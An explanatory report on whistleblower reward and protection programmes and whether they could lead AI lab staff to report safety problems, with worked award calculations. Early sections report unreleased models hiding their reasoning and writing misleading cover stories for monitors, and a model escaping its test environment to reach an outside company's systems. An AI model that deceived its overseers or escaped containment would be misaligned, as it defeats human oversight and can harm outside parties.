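# Whistleblower rewards and collective silence among AI lab staff

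## Who knows about safety problems in AI labs, and why they may stay silent

A whistleblower reward is money a government pays to someone whose information leads to a successful enforcement action, usually a percentage of the sum collected. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, runs the best-known programme. According to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 people since 2012.

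A similar programme could in principle cover frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Employees of these companies often learn of a safety problem before anyone outside does, and several colleagues usually know about the same problem. Collective silence occurs when none of them tells anyone with the power to act on it, such as an executive who can delay a release, a board member or a regulator, even if they complain about it to one another. A reward goes to one person or a few, but its effect on collective silence also depends on how the other colleagues respond to it.

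### What staff can see that outsiders cannot

Most obviously, staff know the results of internal tests. Labs test models before releasing them and keep some for internal use, so staff may work for months with a system that nobody outside has tried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that unreleased models had proved difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. They also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. All of the sources are anonymous and some work outside the companies, so the article is better evidence of a widely shared worry than of any particular test result. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements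 that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that it had delayed training a recent model for security reasons.

Staff also see incidents. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident had a victim outside the lab, but if a model escapes and stays within the lab's own network, there may be nobody outside to notice.

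Departures from a lab's own safety policy are harder still to detect from outside. Many labs publish the tests they will run and the safeguards they will apply before releasing a model, but only staff can compare these commitments with what the lab did. In April 2025, for example, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut the safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had run tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. The case is one of sixteen anonymous disclosures, most of them from AI labs, that the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports such insiders, has collected from public sources. AIWI is a campaigning organisation and did not ask the companies for their side. Whether shorter testing breaks a published commitment also depends on how the commitment is worded.

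Many people may know about a safety problem, including the evaluators who ran a test, the engineers who trained the model, the security team and the managers who approved the release. Less senior workers may know too. According to AIWI, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI, whose job is to label and rate material for AI training, reported that the company's Grok model had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Outside researchers invited to test models may also know, though Sayidali and colleagues point out that a lab can withdraw their access if it dislikes what they find.

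Governments have few ways to learn about safety problems in AI labs other than from staff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists safety practices and pre-deployment testing among the areas where the public lacks information, and recommends whistleblower protection as one of several remedies. Mandatory audits, safety evaluations and incident reports could supply some of the same information, but Bullock and Arnold noted in mid-2025 that the United States mostly did not require them. Some states have since gone further, but the Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass a federal AI law and that national policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

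### Unsafe conduct that breaks no law

Much of what worries lab staff may be legal. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical in which a company trains a model that outperforms its rivals. In a routine internal evaluation, the company then finds that, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round a model's safeguards), the model will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own employees consider easy to circumvent, and it misrepresents the test results in public.

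Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether this conduct is illegal. A prosecutor might win a conviction after a disaster under one of the very broad US criminal statutes, but until then an employee has no clear violation to point to, and most whistleblower law depends on one. California's general whistleblower statute, which they consider the most important existing protection for frontier lab staff, covers only reports of lawbreaking. California's newer AI law, SB 53, also covers some dangers that break no law, but only catastrophic ones. An employee who took the hidden results to a government agency in confidence might therefore have no remedy if the company fired her.

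Legislators can close this gap for protection by covering reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking. US law already protects federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, and railroad workers who report hazardous conditions. The gap is harder to close for rewards that are a share of a fine, because an agency cannot fine a company that has broken no rule. The employee in the hypothetical could bring the government valuable information, but there would be no fine to pay her from unless the misrepresented test results also violated some other law, for instance by misleading investors.

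Bullock and Arnold warn that a very broad whistleblower law might let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They support a federal bill that covers only "substantial and specific" dangers, and they accept that it would probably exclude fears about highly speculative future harms. This exclusion matters in AI because some of the gravest concerns are forecasts. One researcher, for example, told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to deceive them. An agency cannot verify that prediction, but it could check an employee's account of a model that concealed its reasoning in a particular test.

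### Rewards, protection and reporting channels

Anti-retaliation laws forbid employers to punish someone for a covered report and give that person a remedy if they do. At best, this protection leaves an employee about as well off as if she had said nothing. A reward can leave her better off, but only if her information leads to a result. The same statute often provides both, but either can exist alone. Protection alone gives an employee little to gain personally from reporting, and if the law offers only a reward, she may lose her job long before any money arrives.

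Reward laws differ in who pursues the wrongdoer. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, explains that under the SEC model, the whistleblower reports to a government agency, which investigates and collects the penalty. Under a qui tam law, the whistleblower sues the violator on the government's behalf and keeps a share of whatever the suit recovers.

Some other payments resemble rewards but serve different purposes. AIWI lists private defence funds that give grants towards AI whistleblowers' legal costs, which reduce the expense of speaking out but offer no gain. Bug bounties pay people who find flaws in a product and report them to its maker. OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty in March for reports of safety and abuse risks across its products. Such a bounty can alert a company to a flaw it missed, but it is of little use to an employee whose complaint is that the company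 already knows about the flaw.

Legal protection can also depend on where a report goes. Staff can use an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or a board committee, or an external one, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Bullock and Arnold support, would cover internal reports and reports to appropriate government officials, but not disclosures to the media or to watchdog groups. All sixteen anonymous disclosures in AIWI's collection went to journalists, so the bill would probably not have protected the people who made them. AIWI also documents six whistleblowers who gave their names. All six tried internal channels first, though several worked at large technology companies rather than frontier labs.

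### Three kinds of collective silence

One reason colleagues who share a concern may all keep quiet is that each is waiting for somebody else to report it. Suppose six evaluators discover that a model passed a test for dangerous capabilities only because the lab ran the test on an older version. All six want the release delayed, and a single report would be enough. Whoever makes the report will annoy management and may damage their own career, so each evaluator hopes that one of the other five will do it. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma, in which one person must make a sacrifice for everyone to benefit, and each would rather it were someone else.

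Staff may also stay silent out of loyalty, by agreement or for money. A safety team might agree to keep a failed containment test to themselves because they believe that their lab is more careful than its competitors, and that a scandal would only help a worse company get ahead. Nobody on this team is hoping that a colleague will report the failure, and most would see a report as a betrayal. Money can also keep people silent, as it did when OpenAI, until 2024, pressed departing employees to give up their right to criticise the company or lose equity they had already earned.

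In other teams, each person would speak up, but only if others did. An engineer who sees signs that a model is hiding its reasoning may not fully trust her own interpretation. She may also expect managers to dismiss a lone complaint and remember who made it. Managers would find it much harder to dismiss ten engineers with the same observation, but none of the ten knows that the others agree. One solution is to act as a group, as thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind did when they signed the "Right to Warn" open letter in June 2024.

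A reward may work differently depending on why staff stay silent. If they are waiting for one another to speak, it gives them a reason to go first. If loyalty or pay holds the group together, the reward has to outweigh it. A reward does little for someone who fears standing alone unless it also brings others forward.

Nobody knows how common each kind is at AI labs. Cases are documented only when somebody eventually speaks, and AIWI's summaries do not explain why that person's colleagues had kept quiet. One team may also contain all three kinds.

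### Where things stand in December 2026

There appears to be no whistleblower reward programme specific to AI safety anywhere. This is more certain for the United States, where lawyers and the specialist press follow whistleblower bills closely, than for other countries. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect whistleblowers from retaliation but not pay them, has not become law. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill was still pending in early November, after its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried in late September to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent.

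The closest proposal, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines the government collects for illegal exports of American semiconductors, the chips on which developers train AI models. Senator Mark Warner's office reports in *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) that the Senate passed the bill unanimously in May. The bill is modelled on the SEC programme. It would not pay a lab employee for evidence of a failed safety test.

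In October 2026 the Department of Justice launched the newest federal reward programme, which offers between $10,000 and $30,000 for tips about fraud on federal health-care and benefit programmes. According to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026), the department may pay as soon as prosecutors bring charges, with $25 million from the Treasury to support the programme. This is relevant to AI because it shows that a reward need not be a share of a fine. However, the programme still requires a crime, and many AI safety concerns do not involve one.

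That could change if Congress gives AI companies more legal duties. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand the reporting of safety incidents and to require disclosure and audits where AI systems help to build new models. Such a bill would make some unsafe but currently legal conduct a violation. It would not pay anyone for reporting that conduct, but a later reward programme could.

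## How existing reward programmes decide whom to pay and how much

Suppose an evaluator at an AI lab learns that the company told investors its newest model had passed a test for dangerous capabilities, but she knows the lab ran the test on an older version. A company that lies to investors can violate securities law even if its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so she could take her evidence to the SEC. Whether the SEC pays her, and how much, depends on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the reward programme, and on the SEC's rules under it.

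### Which tips qualify

The evaluator can send her tip through the SEC's website or by post. If she wants to stay anonymous, a lawyer must file it for her, and she has to reveal her identity to the SEC before it will pay.

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays only for information that a person volunteers. If investigators have already asked the evaluator about the test, a later tip from her on the same subject does not qualify. The information must also be original, which means it comes from her own knowledge or analysis. What she learns from colleagues at work can count as her own knowledge, so she need not have run the test herself.

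The tip must then contribute to a successful case. The SEC turns down people whose tips its enforcement staff never received or used, and people who did not send their information to the SEC. An evaluator who gives her evidence only to a journalist therefore gets nothing, even if the article prompts an SEC investigation. A tip sent after an investigation has begun can still qualify. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted an award to someone who explained complicated transactions to investigators already working on a case and pointed them to witnesses and documents.

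A whistleblower may report inside the company first, but the SEC does not require it. If she does, she has 120 days to bring the same information to the SEC, which then treats her tip as if it had arrived on the day of her internal report. This gives her priority over a colleague who goes to the SEC in the meantime. If the company investigates her complaint and reports itself to the SEC, she can also get credit for what the company found.

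Officers, directors and compliance staff face tighter limits because the SEC does not want them to collect rewards for problems they are employed to handle. They can usually claim only if they need to report to prevent serious harm or obstruction of an investigation, or if 120 days have passed since they told the right people inside the company. The rules do not mention AI safety evaluators. A lab might argue that someone who checks its models against its published safety policy does compliance work, but nobody appears to have tested that argument.

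### How the SEC sets the sum

The SEC pays only if a case ends in monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. When one does, the agency posts a notice on its website, and anyone who thinks their tip contributed has 90 days to apply. Staff make a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest, and the Commission then issues a final order.

The reward is a percentage of the money that the SEC collects:

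reward = *p* × *C*

The SEC pays a whistleblower a share *p*, between 10 and 30 percent, of *C*, the sum collected. Money that other authorities collect in related cases can count towards *C* too, but money that has been ordered and not yet collected does not. In a 2025 case, a person who had helped investigators with complicated transactions received no payment at the time of the final order because the SEC had not yet collected anything.

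Since December 2020, the SEC has started from the maximum award, 30 percent of the money collected, when it does not expect that award to exceed $5 million (collections of up to about $16.7 million) and nothing counts against the applicant. It can still pay less if the applicant gave little help, or if a maximum award would conflict with the public interest or the programme's aims. In larger cases the SEC weighs several factors, but it may not lower the percentage merely because the award would be large.

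The annual report describes the significance of the information as a critical factor in setting the percentage. An applicant can also earn more by helping investigators, by using the company's internal reporting system, or by exposing an ongoing violation that is hurting investors. Applicants receive less if they delayed unreasonably, were personally involved in the misconduct, or interfered with that system. In fiscal 2025 the SEC cut eight awards for delay, four for involvement and none for interference.

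An employee who took part in the misconduct can still be eligible for an award. Suppose an evaluator wrote a misleading test summary on her manager's orders. The SEC could pay her a lower percentage, and when calculating her award it would exclude any penalty she had to pay herself and any sanctions based mainly on conduct she planned or directed. A criminal conviction related to the case would disqualify her.

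If the SEC ordered the lab to pay $12 million and collected all of it, the evaluator's award would be between $1.2 million and $3.6 million. She could expect the higher figure if she reported promptly, helped investigators and had no part in the deception. If the SEC collected only $900,000 of the $12 million, her award would be between $90,000 and $270,000. If the SEC ordered the lab to pay only $900,000, she would receive nothing.

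The 30 percent limit applies to all claimants together. If six evaluators qualified in the $12 million case, they would share at most $3.6 million, or $600,000 each if the SEC divided it equally. The SEC doesn't have to do so, and when people report separately, it often considers whose information mattered more and who reported first. Colleagues can also file as joint whistleblowers. In fiscal 2025, one such group shared more than $4.5 million for exposing their employer's misrepresentations about an investment project, and another shared about $12 million.

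### How many people get paid, and how long they wait

| Fiscal year (ends 30 September) | Tips | People awarded money | Total awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | 68 | about $600 million |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | 47 | over $255 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | over $60 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | over $158 million |

The tip totals overstate how many people use the programme. According to Mondaq's *Top Takeaways From The Annual Report On The SEC's Whistleblower Program*, two individuals sent more than 14,000 tips in 2024 and nearly 7,000 in 2023. Excluding theirs, the number of tips changed little between 2022 and 2024. The same two people sent about 12,000 tips in 2025, while everyone else sent about 15,000, up from roughly 11,000 the year before.

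The SEC's decisions on award applications are a better guide to the chance of a reward than the table's ratio of one award to 400 tips, because the people who received awards in 2026 sent their tips in earlier years, and one person can send many. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, so about 15 percent succeeded. These people had all applied after a case had produced large sanctions, though some had only a weak claim to have helped. The SEC also permanently barred five applicants that year, which it can do when people repeatedly make frivolous claims.

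A few large awards make up much of the total. Legal 500's *SEC Whistleblower Awards Are Rebounding* (2026) lists one of more than $50 million in April 2026, for a tip that led to an investigation of misleading disclosures to investors, and one of $20 million in June. Together they make up over two-fifths of the year's total. In March, three people shared about $570,000. Awards are also spread unevenly over the year. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency refused all 24 claims it decided in the first three months of the fiscal year.

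Whistleblower lawyers disagree about the direction of the programme. Legal 500's article presents the larger awards of 2026 as a reason to come forward. Smoak, who also writes for a firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the SEC has become stingier but sees continued support for the programme inside the agency (*SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, 2026). Future awards may depend more on how many cases the SEC brings. It filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down from 784 in 2023, and obtained orders for $1.095 billion, according to Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026). Fewer large penalties now should mean fewer awards in a few years.

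An applicant can wait years to be paid, because the investigation, any litigation, the review of her claim and the collection of the money all have to come first. The SEC's report for 2025 gives no average waiting time. Payment may also lag behind the SEC's decision to make an award. The SEC paid out about $170 million in fiscal 2025, nearly three times what it awarded that year, so most of the money was for awards made in earlier years. The National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, is campaigning against what it calls "crippling delays" in the programme.

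### Other US programmes

Most other federal programmes also pay a percentage, but they differ in the wrongdoing they cover and in how they treat several people with the same information.

| Programme | Conduct covered | Minimum case | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Securities violations | Over $1 million in sanctions | 10–30% of money collected |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Violations in futures and other derivatives markets | Over $1 million in sanctions | 10–30% of money collected |
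| Internal Revenue Service | Unpaid tax | Over $2 million in dispute | 15–30% of money collected |
| Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) | Money laundering and sanctions violations | Over $1 million in sanctions | 10–30% of money collected |
| False Claims Act (qui tam) | Fraud against the government | None | 15–25% if the government takes over the case, 25–30% if it does not |
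| Vehicle-safety programme | Dangerous vehicle defects and failures to report them | Over $1 million in sanctions | 10–30% of money collected |
| Justice Department, Criminal Division | Listed corporate crimes | Over $1 million in net forfeiture | Discretionary share of the forfeiture |
| Justice Department, Antitrust Division | Antitrust crimes that affect the Postal Service | $1 million in criminal fines or recoveries | 15–30% |
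| Justice Department, Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program (WHIP) | Health-care and benefit fraud | Criminal charges | $10,000–$30,000 |

The CFTC programme closely resembles the SEC's. In September, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) reported a sum that matches the SEC's total for the whole year. In November, the CFTC awarded over $11 million to 14 people (Claims Journal, *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips*, 2026).

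Under the False Claims Act, the whistleblower instead files a lawsuit under seal, and the Justice Department decides whether to take it over. If the department declines, she can continue at her own expense and keep a larger share of any recovery. The defendant can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim, so even a modest contract can be worth suing over. A later whistleblower generally cannot sue based on the same facts. If two evaluators knew about the same fraud and sued separately, the second to file might get nothing, whereas the SEC could pay both if each had contributed.

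Being first also matters at the Justice Department. Monaco announced the Criminal Division's programme in August 2024 as a way to fill gaps between the existing ones (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks on New Corporate Whistleblower Awards*). She warned that, with very few exceptions, people had to be "first in the door" with something the department did not already know. The Antitrust Division lets several people share a reward, but together they cannot receive more than 30 percent of the fine, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Antitrust Division Offers New Incentives For Reporting Antitrust Violations*. The division excludes anyone who led or started the crime, or who coerced others into it.

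The vehicle-safety programme of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the closest existing model for rewarding AI safety reports. Employees and contractors of car makers, parts suppliers and dealers can claim a reward for information about a defect that is likely to cause a risk of death or serious injury, or about a failure to report such a defect. NHTSA made its first award in 2021, paying more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer who reported the slow recall of faulty engines.

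NHTSA can pay for warnings about danger because US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with safety defects, even if the vehicles meet every technical standard. A manufacturer that hides a dangerous defect has therefore broken the law, and the agency can fine it. No comparable federal law requires an AI lab to withdraw a dangerous model.

NHTSA's programme also expects employees to use an internal channel first if the company has one that protects them from retaliation. An employee can skip this step if she reasonably believes she would suffer retaliation anyway, or that the company already knows about the defect. The second exception would suit AI safety staff, who often complain that managers know about a problem and have decided to go ahead.

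### The Justice Department's October 2026 directive

On 1 October 2026 Colin McDonald, who heads the Justice Department's National Fraud Enforcement Division, issued Directive 26-12 on corporate enforcement. The department had created the division in April to prosecute fraud against taxpayers' money and taxpayer-funded programmes, according to Mondaq.

The directive is mostly about companies. It tells prosecutors to prioritise fraud in health care, government contracts and other public functions, large-scale evasion of government revenue, and fraud involving tariffs, imports or forced labour. National Law Review's *DOJ Issues Corporate Enforcement Directive* reports that prosecutors must give "great weight" to facts such as whether managers knew, whether anyone concealed the conduct, and whether it threatened safety or security when deciding whether to bring charges. A prosecutor could therefore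 treat a contract fraud more seriously because it involved an unsafe AI model, but the directive does not make the lack of safety itself an offence.

McDonald also told the division's leaders to design programmes that encourage whistleblowers, including people who took part in the crime, to come forward with credible information about fraud. The directive set no reward, but 19 days later the department announced WHIP, a programme of fixed payments. These payments are small by the SEC's standards, but Eurasia Review's *Justice Department Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program To Combat Fraud* explains that the department wanted to give people more certainty about the amount and timing. Someone who receives a WHIP payment can still claim a larger award from another programme later.

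WHIP is less generous to people who took part in the crime than the directive might suggest. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Launches Whistleblower Rewards Program Offering Payouts Before Convictions*, the programme excludes those who participated meaningfully, though the department may consider those whose role was minimal. Officers, directors and compliance staff face restrictions like those at the SEC, with a similar exception after 120 days. The department also says that if a company retaliates against a whistleblower, or uses confidentiality agreements to stop her from speaking to prosecutors, it may count this against the company when it later seeks credit for cooperating.

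All of these payments are at the department's discretion. The Treasury's $25 million would cover about 830 to 2,500 rewards over a three-year pilot.

### Rewards outside the United States

The United Kingdom has been more cautious about paying informants, but in November 2025 its tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, launched a scheme that can pay 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects in cases worth at least £1.5 million. The Competition and Markets Authority pays up to £250,000 for information about cartels. Neither scheme covers AI safety, or even misleading statements to investors.

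In Canada, the Ontario Securities Commission pays up to C$5 million for tips about securities violations. South Korea's public-interest whistleblower law is broader, covering violations of listed statutes that endanger public health or safety. Rewards under that law depend mainly on whether the report brings money to the government, so a warning about lawful conduct would not normally earn one.

Lab staff outside the United States can also use the American programmes. The SEC accepts tips from abroad, and in fiscal 2025 Canada and the United Kingdom were the largest foreign sources. A Google DeepMind researcher in London could claim a reward for evidence that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had misled its shareholders.

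### What an AI lab employee could claim for today

The SEC offers the most plausible route, provided that the lab deceived investors about something they cared about. A failed containment test might well matter to investors if it would delay the model's release or expose the company to lawsuits. A specific false claim, such as that the model passed a named test, makes a much stronger case than a promise to "take safety seriously", which courts tend to treat as too vague to mislead anyone. The evaluator would also need to show that investors might rely on the false statement. One made to a journalist could count, but one in a memo that never left the safety team probably would not.

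Bracewell's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* notes that the SEC still describes AI disclosures as an area of concentration, even as it brings fewer cases overall. Whistleblowers may find it harder to meet the minimum penalty for an award than to interest the agency. In 2024 the SEC penalised two investment advisers for false claims about their use of AI, but they paid only $400,000 between them, too little for any award.

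An employee could also sue under the False Claims Act if a lab knowingly gave a federal agency false test results to win or keep a contract. Cybersecurity cases show how this might work. In 2025 the defence contractor Raytheon and a related company agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that they had not met the security requirements in their government contracts, and the former engineering director who brought the suit received about $1.5 million. An AI case would be easier to bring if the contract specified a safety test or safeguard. NAVEX's *Analyzing The U.S. Department Of Justice's New Whistleblower Rewards Programs* (2025) explains that the Justice Department added corporate procurement fraud to the Criminal Division's programme in May 2025, so that programme may also apply.

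Rewards are harder to get for reporting export control violations, because no current programme pays specifically for violations of the chip rules. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would create one. An employee who learned that her company had supplied restricted chips to a Chinese buyer might still qualify for a reward if the same conduct broke economic sanctions, which the FinCEN and Criminal Division programmes cover, or if the company lied to customs officials. She would need a lawyer to tell her which laws the shipment had broken before she could judge whether a reward was possible.

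### Safety concerns that earn nothing

Many of the concerns that matter most to lab staff fit none of these routes. In Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical, a lab releases a model with weak safeguards against cyberattacks and misrepresents its test results. Only the misrepresentation could lead to a reward, so an employee who reported the danger could claim nothing if the lab had been honest about the results. The same is true of a report that a model hides its reasoning from the people monitoring it, or a researcher's forecast that the next model will be impossible to control.

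Even a tip about illegal conduct may earn nothing. When an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's systems, the incident raised obvious questions under computer-crime law, but none of the US programmes described here pays for tips about computer crime as such. To qualify for a reward, an employee with inside knowledge of a similar incident would have to show that the company had also misled investors, defrauded the government or committed some other offence on a programme's list.

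As a result, the size of a reward can have little to do with how serious the danger is. An employee might receive millions of dollars for exposing a false statement about a minor test, while a colleague who reports a much worse problem that the company has honestly disclosed receives nothing. Staff who hope for a reward also have an incentive to describe safety concerns as financial fraud and take them to investigators who know more about securities than about AI.

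*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes a dedicated office that would receive tips about violations of AI regulations and pay 10 to 30 percent of the resulting sanctions, as the SEC and CFTC do. People could report anonymously through a lawyer or an online platform. The office could employ investigators who understood a failed containment test, but it would still need regulations that applied to labs and fines large enough to fund rewards.

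California's SB 53 penalises large frontier developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks or make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It caps the penalty at $1 million per violation and gives whistleblowers no share of it. If California copied the SEC's formula, including its requirement of more than $1 million in sanctions, a single violation could never produce an award. Without that threshold, a 30 percent share of the penalty for one violation would be worth at most $300,000.

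## What a reward would have to outweigh at an AI lab

A 30 percent share of one SB 53 penalty would be at most $300,000, which is several years' pay for most people. But an AI lab employee may hold much more than that in company shares, which she could lose by reporting, and she might never receive the reward.

### One employee's decision as a sum

Consider an evaluator who knows that her lab concealed a failed safety test and is deciding whether to tell a regulator. If she weighs the gains against the losses, she will report when

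*q* × *A* + *V* > *E* + *K* + *L* + *R*

On the left, *q* is the chance she receives an award, *A* is the size of the award, and *V* is what the prospect of stopping the harm is worth to her. *V* is smaller if she doubts her report will change anything. On the right, *E* is the equity she can expect to lose, *K* is the damage to her career, *L* is her legal costs, and *R* is the loss of her colleagues' respect. Nobody can put an exact dollar value on *V* or *R*, but the other terms give a rough idea of how strongly she would have to feel to report.

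Suppose an employee reports her lab, the lab would pay a $1 million penalty, and the law would give her 30 percent of it, or $300,000. If she has a 20 percent chance of receiving that money, her expected reward is $60,000. Suppose she also holds $2 million in unvested equity, shares the company has promised her but that she loses if she leaves before a set date. If she has a 50 percent chance of losing her job for reporting, her expected loss is $1 million, nearly 17 times the expected reward.

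These figures are illustrative, but $2 million is realistic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked losing nearly that much in equity in 2024, according to Sayidali and colleagues, though his had already vested.

Ignoring the other costs for now, the evaluator would report without a reward only if stopping the harm were worth more than $1 million to her. The reward lowers that figure to $940,000, so it changes the decision only for someone who values stopping the harm at an amount between the two.

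The award would have to be $5 million to cover the lost equity alone, because a 20 percent chance of $5 million is worth $1 million. To pay that award, the government would have to collect about $16.7 million from the lab at a 30 percent share, or $50 million at a 10 percent share.

Even a $5 million award might not persuade her. If her chance of an award does not depend on whether she keeps her job, there is a 40 percent chance that she loses the equity and receives nothing. Most people would want extra compensation for that risk. If the award took five years to arrive and she discounted future money at 5 percent a year, it would have to be about $6.4 million to be worth $5 million to her now. Whistleblower lawyers often work for a share of the award, and if hers took a third, the award would have to be about $9.6 million and the sanction about $32 million.

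A 20 percent chance may also be too optimistic. At the SEC, only about 15 percent of applicants succeeded in fiscal 2025, even after their cases had produced large sanctions. An insider with test logs would have better odds than the average tipster. But if her chance were only 5 percent, the award would have to be $20 million. Companies can also reduce the penalty that any award would come from. The law firm Debevoise, in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advises them to investigate AI complaints quickly so they are ready to decide whether to self-report, and regulators often reduce penalties for companies that do.

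### Careers, colleagues and legal protection

Lost future earnings may exceed the lost equity. Suppose the evaluator earns $1 million a year, and reporting would shut her out of the leading labs for three years. If she could earn $300,000 a year elsewhere, she would lose $2.1 million. A 25 percent chance of that outcome adds about $525,000 to her expected loss, and about $2.6 million to the award she would need. A few researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

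Speaking out does not always end a career in AI. AIWI reports that two former OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, now work at Anthropic, and that a third, Jacob Hilton, runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. But their experience may not apply to an employee who gives a regulator evidence against her current employer. They signed a public letter about the industry as a whole, and a rival lab may be more forgiving of OpenAI's critics than of its own critics.

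Employees from abroad can lose their right to stay in the country as well as their careers. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa usually has no more than 60 days after losing her job to find a new sponsor, change her immigration status or leave.

The loss of colleagues' regard could also weigh heavily in a small industry. Beri and Baker describe AI as relatively tight-knit, and quote the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the San Francisco "rumour mill". According to National Law Review's *Will the SEC's Proposed Whistleblower Rules Undermine the Deterrent Effect*, Senator Grassley cited the SEC's Inspector General in arguing that a high reward can make up for both professional and social sanctions. This is more convincing for professional sanctions, since money can replace a salary. A large payment might lower an employee's standing further if her former colleagues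 concluded that she had reported them for the money.

Legal protection reduces a whistleblower's expected loss, which can be cheaper than raising the expected award. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that many state anti-retaliation laws let employees recover economic damages and legal fees. If the evaluator had an even chance of recovering her equity in court after losing her job, her expected loss would fall from $1 million to $500,000. The award needed to cover that loss would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million, and the sanction needed to produce that award would fall from $16.7 million to $8.3 million.

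Anonymity could help her even more. If reporting through a lawyer cut her chance of losing the job from 50 to 10 percent, an award of $1 million would be enough. She may not be able to count on staying anonymous at a lab, where perhaps six people know about a particular test and managers can guess which of them talked.

Neither legal protection nor anonymity fully shields whistleblowers. Masaki Iwasaki, a legal scholar who studies whistleblower rewards, told Whistleblower Network News that bans on retaliation do not fully prevent dismissals and informal blacklisting. Iwasaki said governments should also offer rewards that reflect the risks whistleblowers take.

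### Penalties under the new AI laws

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither law pays whistleblowers. The table shows what an employee could expect if each law gave her 30 percent of the maximum penalty and she had a 20 percent chance of receiving it.

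| Law | Maximum penalty | 30% award | Value at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| RAISE Act, later violation | $3 million | $900,000 | $180,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €500 million or less | €15 million | €4.5 million | €900,000 |
| EU AI Act, turnover of €10 billion | €300 million | €90 million | €18 million |

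Only the European penalties come close to covering the evaluator's $1 million loss. A fine on a large lab could be well below the maximum and still fund an adequate award. For a lab with a turnover of €10 billion, a fine of about a twentieth of the maximum would be enough.

The American penalties are too small to reach $16.7 million unless a lab commits many violations. California would have to prove 17 at the maximum penalty. New York would need seven, if every violation after the first counted as a repeat. An SEC-style threshold would also rule out any award for a single SB 53 violation or a first RAISE Act violation, because the penalty would have to exceed $1 million, which is the maximum for each.

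A more generous percentage would not solve the problem. Even if California gave the evaluator the entire $1 million penalty, a 20 percent chance of receiving it would be worth only $200,000. California also should not give her the full amount. Beri and Baker explain that a reward must be smaller than the sanction, or employees and companies could profit by arranging violations together and splitting the proceeds.

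Legislators set these ceilings to punish companies, not to pay whistleblowers, and may have good reasons for keeping them low. But *Whistle Blowing*, a formal model of rewards under the False Claims Act, identifies a gap between private and social incentives, and low ceilings widen it. A report that prevented a billion-dollar cyberattack might give the evaluator a 20 percent chance of receiving $300,000.

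### Why people report anyway

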